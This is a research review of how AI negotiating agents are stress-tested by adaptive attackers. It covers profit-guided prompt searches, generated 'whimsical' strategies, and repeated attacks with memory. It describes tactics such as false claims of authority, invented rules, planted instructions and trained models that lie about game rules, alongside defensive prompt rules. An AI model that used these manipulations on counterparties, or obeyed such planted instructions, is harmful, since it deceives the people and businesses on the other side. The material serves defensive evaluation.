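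Some competitions let the pool of opponents change. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held every year since 2010, has a human-agent league called *HAN*, where entrants can watch their scores in regular tournaments and upload new versions until the deadline. Entrants can therefore adapt somewhat between tournaments, but they are still adapting to the field as a whole.

Regularities in the test can matter as much as the choice of opponents. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) cites MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent. MiCRO beat the strongest entrants from four editions of ANAC by exploiting regularities in the competition's negotiation problems. Winning ANAC was therefore weaker evidence of general bargaining skill than it had seemed.

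Their own experiment adds competition for customers, which one-on-one tests leave out. Nine kinds of negotiating program acted as shippers and freight carriers, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. One carrier program had trained only in isolated negotiations. It beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce its rate of successful matches fell from 62% to 16%. None of the nine came first in every market condition and role. All of them stayed fixed during the tournament, so even this richer test doesn't measure how well any of them would do against a rival that studies it.

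### What fixed tests do well

Fixed opponents are still useful for some purposes. They are easy to set up and run, since a persona takes one paragraph to write and a formula needs almost no computation. A developer can repeat the test after each change to an agent and see whether an old fault has returned. Fixed opponents also allow a fairer comparison between agents than a search for attacks does, because every agent faces the same problem. If a search finds a damaging attack on one agent and none on another, the second agent may be stronger, or the search may have missed one.

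Holding the setting constant also lets a tester compare an agent with a theoretical standard. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses fixed prompts to isolate the model's own effect on the outcome of a supply-chain negotiation. In the bargaining game it studies, theory predicts that rational parties will agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. Any further delay therefore counts as a departure from rational play, and the study can calculate how much of the surplus that delay destroys.

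TERMS-Bench takes this approach furthest. Its episodes cover ordinary bargaining, bargaining with a counterpart who is in a hurry, and cases where no acceptable deal exists. In each situation, every model plays 100 episodes against each of the six types of counterpart.

The share of deals closed is a poor measure of how well a model bargains. Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 93% of the deals that were possible. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% but captured only 52% of the available surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer and captured 69%. A rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer captured 39% of the surplus, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

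Because Zhang and colleagues know each counterpart's hidden traits, they can also find out why a model falls short of the best possible play. They reran the same episodes, giving the model either the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's traits or the traits themselves. For Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities closed 18% of the gap to the best possible play, and the traits closed another 53%. The remaining 29% came from poor use of that information. For GPT-4o-mini, poor use of information accounted for 98% of the gap, so better guesses about opponents would barely improve its play. A test against another language model couldn't separate these causes, because nobody knows what probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to such a counterpart's traits.

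The ranking of the 11 models tested stayed much the same when prices and descriptions from 831 Amazon products replaced invented ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In another version, which counted business profit over 192 purchasing scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the profit it could have made, compared with 50% for the best simple rule and 80% for GPT-4o-mini. These versions changed the goods and the accounting but kept the same programmed counterparts, so they don't test whether the results hold against other opponents.

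For someone designing a defense, the most useful finding is that all 13 models did worse against the two types of counterpart that gave honest hints about their stance than against two others that followed similar bargaining rules but gave few hints. The models lost between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points of the available surplus, even though they should do at least as well with more information. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to friendly messages that led the models to concede too much and pressure that made their play brittle. The program that produced these messages took no account of their effect on the model, but an attacker who knew of this weakness could choose every message to exploit it.

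## How an adaptive counterpart finds a weakness

An adaptive counterpart can find a weakness by trial and error, without knowing why the model has it. How soon it succeeds depends on what it can observe and how many attempts it can make.

### What an attacker may know

Security researchers usually sort attackers by their access to the target model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) calls an attacker black-box if it can only send inputs and see outputs, gray-box if it also knows part of the design, such as the prompt, and white-box if it has the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Most counterparts in a negotiation have black-box or gray-box access, but what they can learn still varies widely.

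A counterpart at least knows how each negotiation ended. A supplier that tries one approach in January and another in February can compare the two prices and keep the approach that got the higher one. It can rank whole strategies this way, but it can't tell which message moved the price from the outcomes alone.

A transcript can show an adaptive counterpart which tactic may have worked. If a seller held out at 60 for six turns and dropped to 48 after the buyer mentioned a deadline, the buyer can keep the deadline and vary everything else. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested agents against instructions hidden in the text the agents read. After each attempt, the attacker saw the transcript and whether the attempt had succeeded, but never the developer's prompt or a list of the defenses. They describe their setup as permissive, partly because it allows many attempts. Outside the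 laboratory, an attacker risks being caught with each failed attempt.

With a private copy of the agent, the attacker avoids that risk and can return to the same point in a negotiation to try a different message. But it needs to know which model to copy. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that language models can often recognize the family of the model they are talking to, most reliably when it is their own. A supplier's agent might therefore work out which family of model to rent, although the rented model would still lack the developer's prompt and rules.

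An attacker that has the defense's text can make a much closer copy of the defense. It can also discard the tactics that the rules warn against before its first attempt. With access to the weights, it could calculate how small changes to a message affect the model's output. But Nasr and colleagues found such calculations unreliable for attacking language models and recommend methods that work on the text directly, so keeping the weights secret protects an agent less than one might expect.

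The amount of practice a counterpart gets can matter more than what it knows about the agent. A supplier with the agent's full prompt but only one chance to negotiate may well do worse than a supplier that starts with no information but can rehearse a thousand times.

### Knowledge without search

Language models make poor use of private information about the other side. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, buyer and seller sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some negotiations, only one side knew both reservation prices. Theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the surplus, but informed sellers captured 28% to 42% of it and informed buyers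 32% to 37%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side conceded too much in response to the uninformed side's extreme opening offers.

The informed sellers that conceded too much in Salesforce's tests did not misunderstand the buyers either. Cosentino and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Requiring them to name a concession and a demand before every offer did not make the deals more efficient.

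A record of past negotiations doesn't help much by itself. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated with each other 20 times, with access to the history and instructions to learn from it. Across 49 combinations of prompts, the average result in the last five negotiations was mostly about the same as in the first five.

A test can give an attacker a lot of information and still be weak, because an attacker that plays once, or plays many times without comparing alternatives, may never profit from what it knows.

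### A search guided only by profit

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach, giving the attacker very little information and a lot of practice. They adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which other researchers had developed to find prompts that make a model break its safety rules. Such methods commonly use a second language model to judge how well each attempt worked, but Wang and colleagues scored attempts by the attacker's profit instead.

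The attacker is GPT-5.2 with a prompt containing instructions on how to negotiate. In each round, a program takes up to four such prompts and produces three variants of each. Every variant plays several negotiations against the target, whose model and prompt stay fixed. The program averages the attacker's surplus for each variant and keeps the four most profitable for the next round. After five rounds, it returns the best one.

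The search is small, with at most 12 variants in a round and 60 in total. Wang and colleagues do not report how many negotiations they ran for each variant during the search. In their pseudocode, the program selects prompts for the next round only from the new variants, so it drops a strong prompt if none of that prompt's variants scores well. A search that kept its best prompt from every round might have produced a stronger attack.

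The program that selects the variants uses only profit, so it keeps a lie or a polite offer if it is profitable. No person or model labels any message as an attack. The program doesn't use the target's replies, though the attacker reads them during a negotiation as any other counterpart would.

### Results in four games

The chip rental was one of four games. Each lasted at most ten turns and let the players send free messages along with their formal moves.

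In the ultimatum game, two players divide 100 and each has a private cost of 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 40. Both can make proposals, unlike in the standard ultimatum game. In the auction, two bidders who each value an item at 30 can talk before each submits a secret bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In the provision-point game, two players decide how much to contribute to a shared project that is worth 70 to each of them. If their contributions together reach 100, the project goes ahead. Otherwise, both get their money back.

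Wang and colleagues attacked six models in each game. They then ran the original attacker and the optimized one for 20 negotiations each. The table gives the attacker's mean surplus before and after the search.

| Target | Ultimatum | Chip rental | Auction | Provision point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 12.2 → 29.15 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.45 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 14.49 → 20.49 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
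| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 24.55 → 48.5 | 6.8 → 24.05 | 17.25 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.25 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 9.15 → 27.6 | 16.0 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.4 | 19.68 → 40.5 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.75 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.1 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 7.62 → 16.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

The attacker's profit rose in all 24 cases. In the ultimatum game, its profit started at about 20 against every target, an even split, and ended between 39.1 and 65.0. As in the chip rental, the target lost by agreeing whenever the attacker earned more than 40. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker earned 65 in every negotiation, taking 95 of the 100 and leaving the target 5 to cover a cost of 30.

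In the ultimatum game, the original attacker's profits against the six models were within 2 points of each other, which would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2. After the search, the attacker earned 26 points more from GPT-OSS-120B than from GPT-5.2.

In the provision-point game, a player can earn at most 70, and only by contributing nothing. GPT-OSS-120B must therefore have paid at least 100 every time for a project worth 70 to it. The auction is less damaging, because a losing bidder pays nothing and only misses out on potential profit. Even so, the attacker paid less than 1 on average for the item when bidding against GPT-OSS-120B.

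### What an average can hide

GPT-5.2's result in the ultimatum game looks almost harmless. The attacker's mean surplus was 39.1, just under the 40 that a deal creates, so a reader might conclude that GPT-5.2 gave away nearly everything but did not lose. Yet in a later test of hardened agents, Wang and colleagues give the unhardened GPT-5.2's own mean surplus as −13.1. A deal creates 40 and a failed negotiation creates nothing, so

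share of negotiations that end in a deal = (39.1 − 13.1) / 40 = 0.65

GPT-5.2 made deals in 13 of 20 negotiations. Its average payoff across all 20 was −13.1, so it lost about 20 per deal on average. It seems to have refused about a third of the time and otherwise accepted about 10 of the 100, far below its cost.

This inference assumes that the two means describe the same negotiations, which Wang and colleagues do not state. The numbers fit the assumption well. For each of the other five targets, the two means add up to exactly 40, as they would if every negotiation had ended in a deal. If the attacker earned about 60 in 13 negotiations and nothing in seven, its mean would have a margin of error of about 13.8, which matches the published interval.

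In the chip rental, the attacker's mean against GPT-5.2 was similar, at 36.75, but GPT-5.2 probably behaved quite differently. The margin of error was only 2.3, and one failed deal in 20 would have raised it to about 4, so GPT-5.2 apparently sold every time and kept a little over 3 per rental. A program that rejects every deal below cost would have prevented GPT-5.2's losses in the ultimatum game but made little difference in the chip rental.

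### The tactics that the search selected

Wang and colleagues sorted the optimized attackers' messages into 21 groups by wording and had a language model name the groups. Roughly half of the groups involved false authority or invented rules. The attacker posed as an official or an automated system, claimed that a procedure required a particular answer, or misdescribed how the game calculated payoffs. Some of these messages also threatened penalties for delay.

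Many of the other attacks resemble ordinary bargaining. Attackers anchored the discussion with an extreme first offer, claimed to be in a hurry, asked for the lowest acceptable price or traded small concessions. In one group of messages in the ultimatum game, they just proposed an even split. In the chip rental, four of the six groups consist of messages that one human trader might send another.

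Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics, not on the planted instructions that security tests usually look for. Their categories only partly support this, since several consist of planted instructions. They also do not report the profit from each category, so it is unclear how much the targets would still have lost if a filter had removed every false claim of authority. But a filter can't remove urgency and anchoring without also blocking much honest bargaining.

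### How far the results reach

These games are much simpler than most commercial negotiations. The players settle a single number within ten turns, and the payoffs are fixed in advance. A supply contract also covers delivery dates, quality and liability. These extra terms might give an attacker more to exploit, or they might slow its search by making its profit harder to measure.

The targets had no special defenses. Their prompts described the game, told them to maximize their own payoff and reminded them that they had no need to reveal private information. The large losses therefore show what a search can do to a plainly instructed model. (Wang and colleagues also hardened the agents, but that was a separate test.)

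The comparison also uses only one fixed opponent, the attacker's starting prompt, so the rise in profit measures what the search added to that prompt. A careful developer would use more varied fixed opponents, some of which might have exposed part of the weakness, so the gap between fixed and adaptive tests could be smaller in practice. However, GPT-5.2 was the only attacker model and the search was short, so other attackers might have made more profit.

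Twenty negotiations are enough to estimate the attacker's mean precisely when they all end the same way, as they did against GPT-OSS-120B in the ultimatum game. The estimate is much rougher when results vary between refusal and heavy loss, as they did against GPT-5.2 in the same game, where the interval for the attacker's mean runs from 25 to 53.

The paper labels these as intervals for the increase in profit, but they are centered on the attacker's mean after the search. For GPT-OSS-120B in the ultimatum game, the increase is 44.5 and the interval runs from 65 to 65. An interval for the increase would also have to allow for chance variation in the first 20 negotiations. The direction of the effect is still hardly in doubt. Even the weakest of the 24 results, for Qwen3-32B in the auction, would occur only about 2% of the time if the search had no effect.

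### Practice that changes the attacker's model

An attacker with a copy of the target can train its own model instead of rewriting a prompt. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They trained it in one role against an untrained version in the other, and rewarded it only for its share of the surplus.

The trained buyer had access to the seller's reservation price and learned to lower the price by about 45% of the available surplus. The trained seller, which had access to the buyer's reservation price, raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on the average deal. A separate model rated the agents up to 0.72 points less honest after training, on a scale from 0 to 4, although the reward did not depend on honesty.

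The buyer seems to have learned through practice to use private information. When neither side knew the other's reservation price, the trained buyer lowered the price by only 12% to 21% of the surplus. This reduction may be smaller partly because the buyer had trained only in negotiations where it knew the seller's price.

With practice, a weaker model can learn to beat a stronger one. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion. The two players divided coins over several rounds. In each round, private rock-paper-scissors hands determined which player valued a coin at 10 and which at 1, and each player sent one message before proposing a split. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn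 more than its opponent, and the gap kept growing. Sometimes it misstated which hand beat which, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted the claim. The prompt search also produced invented rules of this kind, and in both cases the attacker was guided only by its own reward.

The same training failed to exploit another agent, which Piche and colleagues had trained to cooperate with cooperative players and answer greed with greed. In eight runs, a learner that practiced against this agent ended up cooperating, because nothing else it tried earned more. This defense depends on having later rounds in which to retaliate and on a game that reveals both hands and both proposals after each round. A seller negotiating one price with a stranger has neither. Greedy agents from a separate training run still outearned the agent in direct play, with 30.0 per round to its 26.2.

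### Simulating the opponent

A counterpart that can't get a copy of an agent can build an imitation of it from their past negotiations. *Opponent Simulation*, published in February 2026, describes a method for doing this in repeated negotiations. The method was designed to help ordinary negotiators, but a hostile one could use it too.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* first shows that adapting to a particular opponent is worthwhile because no single policy is best against every opponent. Any negotiator that speaks first has some opening message it is least likely to send. An opponent could accept any deal that leaves it no worse off, but only if it hears that message, and otherwise walk away. A counterpart that knew this could send the message and take the entire surplus, while the original negotiator would almost always get nothing. Real opponents are not so odd,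 but the argument shows that no strategy is so good that its user could never gain by studying the other side.

The method requires no training. A language model reads the record of earlier negotiations, summarizes the opponent's habits, and then plays the opponent's role. Before sending each real message, the negotiator thinks of five strategies and writes a message for each. It simulates the rest of the negotiation against this imitation once from each message, then sends the message that led to the highest simulated profit.

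The imitation can be useful without being perfect. If its probability for any set of replies is wrong by at most 4 percentage points at each of the opponent's five turns, the predicted payoff of any strategy is off by at most 20% of the largest possible payoff. This guarantee is less useful for free text, because two replies with the same price but different wording count as different replies. In the experiments, though, simulations against the imitation identified the best message more often as the record of past negotiations grew.

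The main tests used a buyer with a budget of 63 and a seller with a cost of 43, and the opponents could also draw on the history. The method increased profits for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, both as buyers and as sellers. On average, it did better than each alternative in the study, although two of the margins were tiny. Running separate simulations usually worked better than asking the model to imagine the whole process in a single response, and for Qwen3 as a buyer, the gain was about four times as large.

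Simulation is expensive but probably affordable for a large contract. In a test with Gemini, considering four messages at a time used about 11 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as ordinary play. Considering ten used about 29 times as many but added little further profit.

The method also kept working for the buyer when the seller's cost changed at random before every negotiation, so the buyer must have learned something about how the seller bargains, not just a number it could reuse. Changing an agent's reservation price for each deal may protect it against a counterpart that remembers old prices, but much less against one that has learned when the agent tends to concede.

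## Rare losses and repeated attempts

A seller that loses money in one negotiation out of 200 will look safe in most short tests. It may still be a good target for a buyer that can retry without limit, loses little when an attempt fails, and remembers what worked.

### Five hand-designed manipulations

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which customers' agents order meals or hire contractors from businesses' agents. To test resistance to manipulation, they wrote misleading descriptions for some businesses. One of their six strategies is an honest description used as a control. The other five are false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and a mild and a strong version of planted instructions.

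Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of the five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the strong planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment only five times, and a dishonest business could receive at most three payments per run, so each manipulation had about 15 chances to work in each market. If the payments were independent, a manipulation that works one time in 20 would have a 46% chance of failing all 15 times, and one that works one time in 200 would have a 93% chance.

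Sonnet 4.5 also had a weakness that none of the five manipulations exploited. In a separate test of how agents choose between competing proposals, it in some cases accepted the first proposal it received in every run. A business could therefore win a sale from a cheaper rival by answering faster, without lying. The simulated businesses could not discover this because Bansal and colleagues did not have the agents learn from earlier results.

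### Strategies generated from encyclopedia articles

Other tests by the same laboratory looked for manipulations that people would be unlikely to think of. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that a language model asked for hostile negotiating tactics produced familiar ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. They therefore gave the model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from game theory to Soviet history, and had it derive about a dozen strategies from each. Many of the roughly 30,000 resulting strategies are absurd. In one, based on an article about neural networks, the buyer claims that the mathematics of its payment software prevents it from paying more.

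The strategies were for a buyer of coffee beans. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4, while the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off than no deal. The two agents have five turns, and Huang and colleagues count a failure only when one of them accepts a deal worse than walking away, so a sale at $4.10 a bean is not a failure.

Because the buyer's budget is limited, pushing the seller into a loss is especially profitable. At $6 a bean, the buyer can afford five beans, and each side gains $10. At $3, it can buy all ten and gain $50, while the seller loses $10.

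GPT-5.1 negotiated with itself 1,000 times without the generated strategies, and neither side took a loss. When the buyer used the strategies, GPT-5.1 as seller took a loss in 0.5% of runs. Against the same buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash took a loss in 0.2% of runs and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in 17.1%.

For GPT-5 the increase is probably real, since a seller with a true loss rate of 0.5% would get through 1,000 runs without a loss less than 1% of the time. But Huang and colleagues give this baseline only for GPT-5, so it is unclear how many of Qwen3-4B's losses came from the strategies and how many from the ordinary mistakes of a small model. The baseline runs were also much alike, scoring 0.85 on a measure of shared wording with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.47 for the runs with strategies. They therefore covered fewer situations than 1,000 more varied conversations would have.

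The two studies do not show the same model passing a hand-designed test and then failing a broader one. Huang and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as nearly immune to the earlier attacks, but they did not include it among their three sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both studies, but as a customer choosing between businesses in the first and as a seller in the second.

Huang and colleagues suspect that absurd strategies work because models have seen few examples of them in training, and they report that the sellers held firm against familiar tactics. Novelty can't be the whole explanation, because familiar tactics can also work once an attacker has refined them. The profit-driven search by Wang and colleagues selected many false claims of authority and extreme first offers.

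The model wrote all 30,000 strategies before the negotiations began, without feedback from the sellers, and nobody refined them, so the pool is a very large set of fixed opponents. The published loss rates are what a buyer could expect if it picked strategies from the pool at random.

### How many tries it takes

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

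The table gives the number of tries a buyer would need at each of the three loss rates.

| Seller | Loss rate per try | Tries for a 50% chance of success | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 347 | 1,497 |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 4 | 16 |

A program can make 139 tries in an afternoon if the seller negotiates with anyone. A short test can easily miss losses this rare. By the same formula, a developer who runs 100 negotiations with a true loss rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of seeing no loss. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, the developer would need 598 negotiations in a row without a loss.

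Losses this rare, like a trick that few tournament entrants use, barely change the average surplus. If the seller's ordinary deals close at $6 a bean and its losing deals at $3, a loss rate of 0.5% lowers its average surplus from $10 to $9.90. Most businesses could tolerate that drop, as long as attackers don't improve with experience.

### Reusing a strategy that worked

The 0.5% is an average over thousands of strategies, and it can arise in very different ways. If every strategy works one time in 200, a buyer learns nothing useful from a success and can expect five losing sales in 1,000 negotiations. If instead one strategy in 200 works every time and the rest never work, a buyer that tries new strategies until one works, and then keeps using it, can expect about 800. A developer who ran each strategy once would see the same 0.5% in both cases.

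The general rule is simple. Let the strategies' success rates have mean *p* and variance *v*, and suppose a strategy picked at random has just worked once. Then

chance that it works again = *p* + *v*/*p*

The variance in success rates can't be negative, so a strategy that has worked is, on average, at least as likely to succeed as a new one, and more likely whenever success rates differ. If one strategy in 20 works 10% of the time and the others never work, the mean success rate is still 0.5%, but a strategy that has worked once will work again 10% of the time, 20 times as often as one picked at random.

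Huang and colleagues do not report success rates for individual strategies, so the gain from reusing a successful strategy against their sellers could be anything from nothing to almost complete control. The gain would also shrink if a company noticed the same odd story in several negotiations and blocked it, or if an update to the underlying model stopped it from working.

### The follow-up on defenses

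Huang and colleagues ended by promising to measure whether agents can resist such strategies. Five days later, on May 11, Microsoft Research published part of the answer in *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that schedule meetings or buy products for a user. It scores them from 0 to 1 on the share of the available value they capture. The four models tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the counterpart is always Gemini 3 Flash.

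A defensive prompt telling agents to check all their information and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score as a buyer by 0.12 but barely changed GPT-4.1's. Most buyers captured almost nothing even from ordinary sellers. Microsoft Research also tested them against hostile sellers with hand-designed or generated strategies. The buyers refused to deal with some of these sellers, but again captured almost nothing when they did negotiate.

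The original question remains mostly open. The score can't fall below zero, so a buyer that pays exactly its reservation price gets the same score as one that pays more, and the benchmark can't show whether a defense makes losing deals rarer. Microsoft Research also didn't generate new strategies against the agents with the defensive prompt.

Training has since greatly improved ordinary bargaining. In August, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that training raised the score of a version of Qwen3-4B from 0.174 to 0.838 as a buyer in an adapted version of the same marketplace. GPT-4.1, which had scored close to zero in May, scored 0.804 there, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The gain is also not evidence that the trained model would resist the strategies that made Qwen3-4B sell at a loss in 17.1% of runs.

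### Fifteen attempts with and without memory

More direct evidence on repeated attempts comes from AI agents in general. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) sets up 21 tasks in which an attacker controls part of what an agent reads, such as a support ticket, an expense claim or an author's reply to reviewers. None is ordinary haggling, but in the closest one, the attacker tries to persuade a merchant in a game to give goods away by claiming to have authority over the game.

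In each contest, a language model attacks for up to 15 rounds and stops at its first success. The attacker has access to its earlier attempts, the agent's replies and some feedback from the scoring program, but the agent has no access to earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five contests for every task and pairing, or 945 in all. The table shows the attack success rate a tester would have reported if they had stopped after different numbers of rounds.

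| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended. The difference between the two strongest defenders could be due to chance, and their order also depends on the scoring. Under a broader rule that counts forbidden text anywhere in the agent's output, Opus does worse than GPT-5.4 (15% compared with 11%).

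Repetition alone could explain much of the increase. Attackers won three of the 945 contests in the first round, or 0.3%, and 15 independent tries at that rate would produce at least one win 4.7% of the time. The actual figure for all defenders was 11.4%. But three wins are too few to measure the first-round rate well. The true rate could be as high as 0.9%, and 15 tries would then give 13% without any learning.

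A separate experiment isolates the effect of memory. On three of the tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, though two of those wins are doubtful because the agent approved code the attacker had already repaired. Attackers without that record also had 15 attempts per contest, but won none of 36. So repeated attempts may achieve very little if the attacker can't vary them based on what has failed. The figure of 139 tries for the bean seller likewise assumes that the buyer keeps drawing varied strategies from the pool.

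The benefit of memory depended heavily on the attacker. With memory, Opus won 11 of its 18 contests and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. Opus was also the stronger attacker in the main experiment, where it won 17% of its contests compared with 5% for GPT-5.4. A developer who tested an agent against GPT-5.4 alone would have found it much safer than a developer who used Opus.

Attackers may learn more easily from a price negotiator than from these agents. The scoring program gave attackers some feedback on how close they had come, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. But in bargaining, every counteroffer provides such feedback.

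### Attacks that work twice

Jain and colleagues also measured what an attacker gains by reusing a successful attack. They replayed the messages from 62 successful attacks three times against each of the three models. The replays worked in 67% of trials against the model that had originally lost, compared with 11.4% for new attacks that had up to 15 rounds to find a weakness. Successes were therefore concentrated in some of the possible attacks, and an attacker who recorded them could succeed more often by reusing them.

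Successful attacks carried over to other models much less often, in 12% of trials. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini 72% of the time, but those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 only 5% of the time. An attacker who wants to reuse an attack therefore benefits from knowing which model it faces.

Weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks as well. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini. Gemini accepted a rejected paper based on forged review scores in 26 of 60, and Opus never did. Opus's overall rate of 7.9% includes a task it fails half the time, and an attacker can choose that task.

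### What helped the defenders

Giving the agent a memory of earlier rounds helped in one comparison. Across three tasks, Opus's attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests without the memory and 17 of 54 with it. Most of the improvement came from one task, extracting action items from meeting notes, where successful attacks fell from 13 of 18 to one. They fell from 13 to 11 on the password task and stayed at five on the paper-review task.

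When Jain and colleagues also told the attacker that it was in a continuing conversation, it won only eight of 54, perhaps because the new instructions made it a weaker attacker. With the same instructions, it won two of 54 against agents that remembered nothing, although the instructions were wrong about those agents. Memory also helps a negotiator only if it can tell that several attempts come from the same counterpart, and a buyer may be able to open a new account for each attempt.

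Adding a paragraph to the agent's prompt that told it to trust the main part of its input when a later addition contradicted it also helped. Across six tasks, this reduced successful attacks from 110 to 70 of 270. This is better evidence than a replay test because the attacker wrote new attacks against the changed agent and could learn from its replies.

The paragraph worked best against false authority. Successful attacks fell from 13 to zero of 45 on the paper-review task and from ten to zero on the game-merchant task. They stayed at 18 of 45 on the password task, and the reductions on the other three could be due to chance. The two zeros are less certain than they look, because all the earlier successes on those tasks were against Gemini, which played only 15 contests on each with the new paragraph. Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. In a small check with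 ordinary requests, the agents gave 23 useful answers out of 30 with the paragraph and 22 without it.

Software around the model can make a larger difference. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organized, teams built defenses for the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and other teams' programs attacked them for up to ten rounds. Attackers beat the organizers' basic version in 29.6% of contests and one of the best entries in 8.5%. That team's agents handled 98% of ordinary requests well at the first attempt, about the same as the basic version. However, the organizers can't confirm that both tests used the same version of the team's software. If contests are independent, an attacker that succeeds in 8.5% of them still has a better than even chance of winning at least one of eight.

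## What happens when hardened negotiators are attacked again

After writing a defense against a damaging attack, a developer can test it by replaying the old attack or by searching for a new attack on the defended agent, called a re-optimized attack. The main published figures on negotiators hardened against a profit-seeking attacker come from replays. Those figures are good, but a defense written from a set of attacks is almost certain to pass a test on the same attacks.

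### Why a replay is easy to pass

If a buyer has won low prices by inventing a marketplace regulation, a rule that tells the seller to ignore invented regulations will probably stop that buyer, but it may do nothing against a buyer with a different story. Huang and colleagues argue that rules in a prompt work against the attacks their writer can imagine and fail unnoticed on the rest. In a replay, the writer doesn't have to imagine the attacks, because the transcripts already show what the attacker will try.

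A replay also favors the defense because the attack was chosen for earning the most from one particular agent with one particular prompt. Some of its success will depend on details of that agent, so almost any change to the prompt could reduce the attacker's profit, whatever the new rules say. A developer could check for this by adding equally long notes on an irrelevant subject instead of the rules and replaying the attack. If the agent's losses still shrink, less of the improvement is due to the content of the rules.

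Replaying an old attack can give a very different result from searching for a new one. Suppose a seller has ten weaknesses, and each attack variant has a 1% chance of hitting each weakness and hits at most one. A search of 60 variants then finds at least one weakness with probability 1 − 0.90⁶⁰, or 99.8%. After the developer fixes that weakness, the old attack fails every time, but a new search of the same size still succeeds with probability 1 − 0.91⁶⁰, or 99.7%. Even after nine such repairs, a search would find the last weakness 45% of the time.

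The example assumes that each repair fixes only one weakness. If all ten attacks led the seller into the same mistake, such as selling below cost, one rule against that mistake might stop them all. Only a new search for attacks can show which case is closer to a real negotiator.

### Rules written from the worst losses

Wang and colleagues hardened the same six models they had exploited with their profit-driven search. They first ranked the attacked negotiations by damage. In three of the four games, they kept those in which the target had lost money although it could have walked away with zero. In the fourth, an auction, a losing bidder pays nothing, so they kept those in which the attacker had earned at least 25 of a possible 30.

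The target model used these transcripts to write the short list of notes that went before its original prompt. The rest of the prompt and the model's weights stayed the same. The attacker that had caused the losses then played against the hardened target.

This test is a little harder than replaying a recording because the attacker writes new messages in each negotiation, but nobody revised the attacker's prompt after the notes were added. Wang and colleagues also report no control with irrelevant notes, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the effect came from the advice and how much came from disturbing a finely tuned attack.

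The table gives the target's mean surplus in the ultimatum game, in which a deal creates a surplus of 40.

| Target | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
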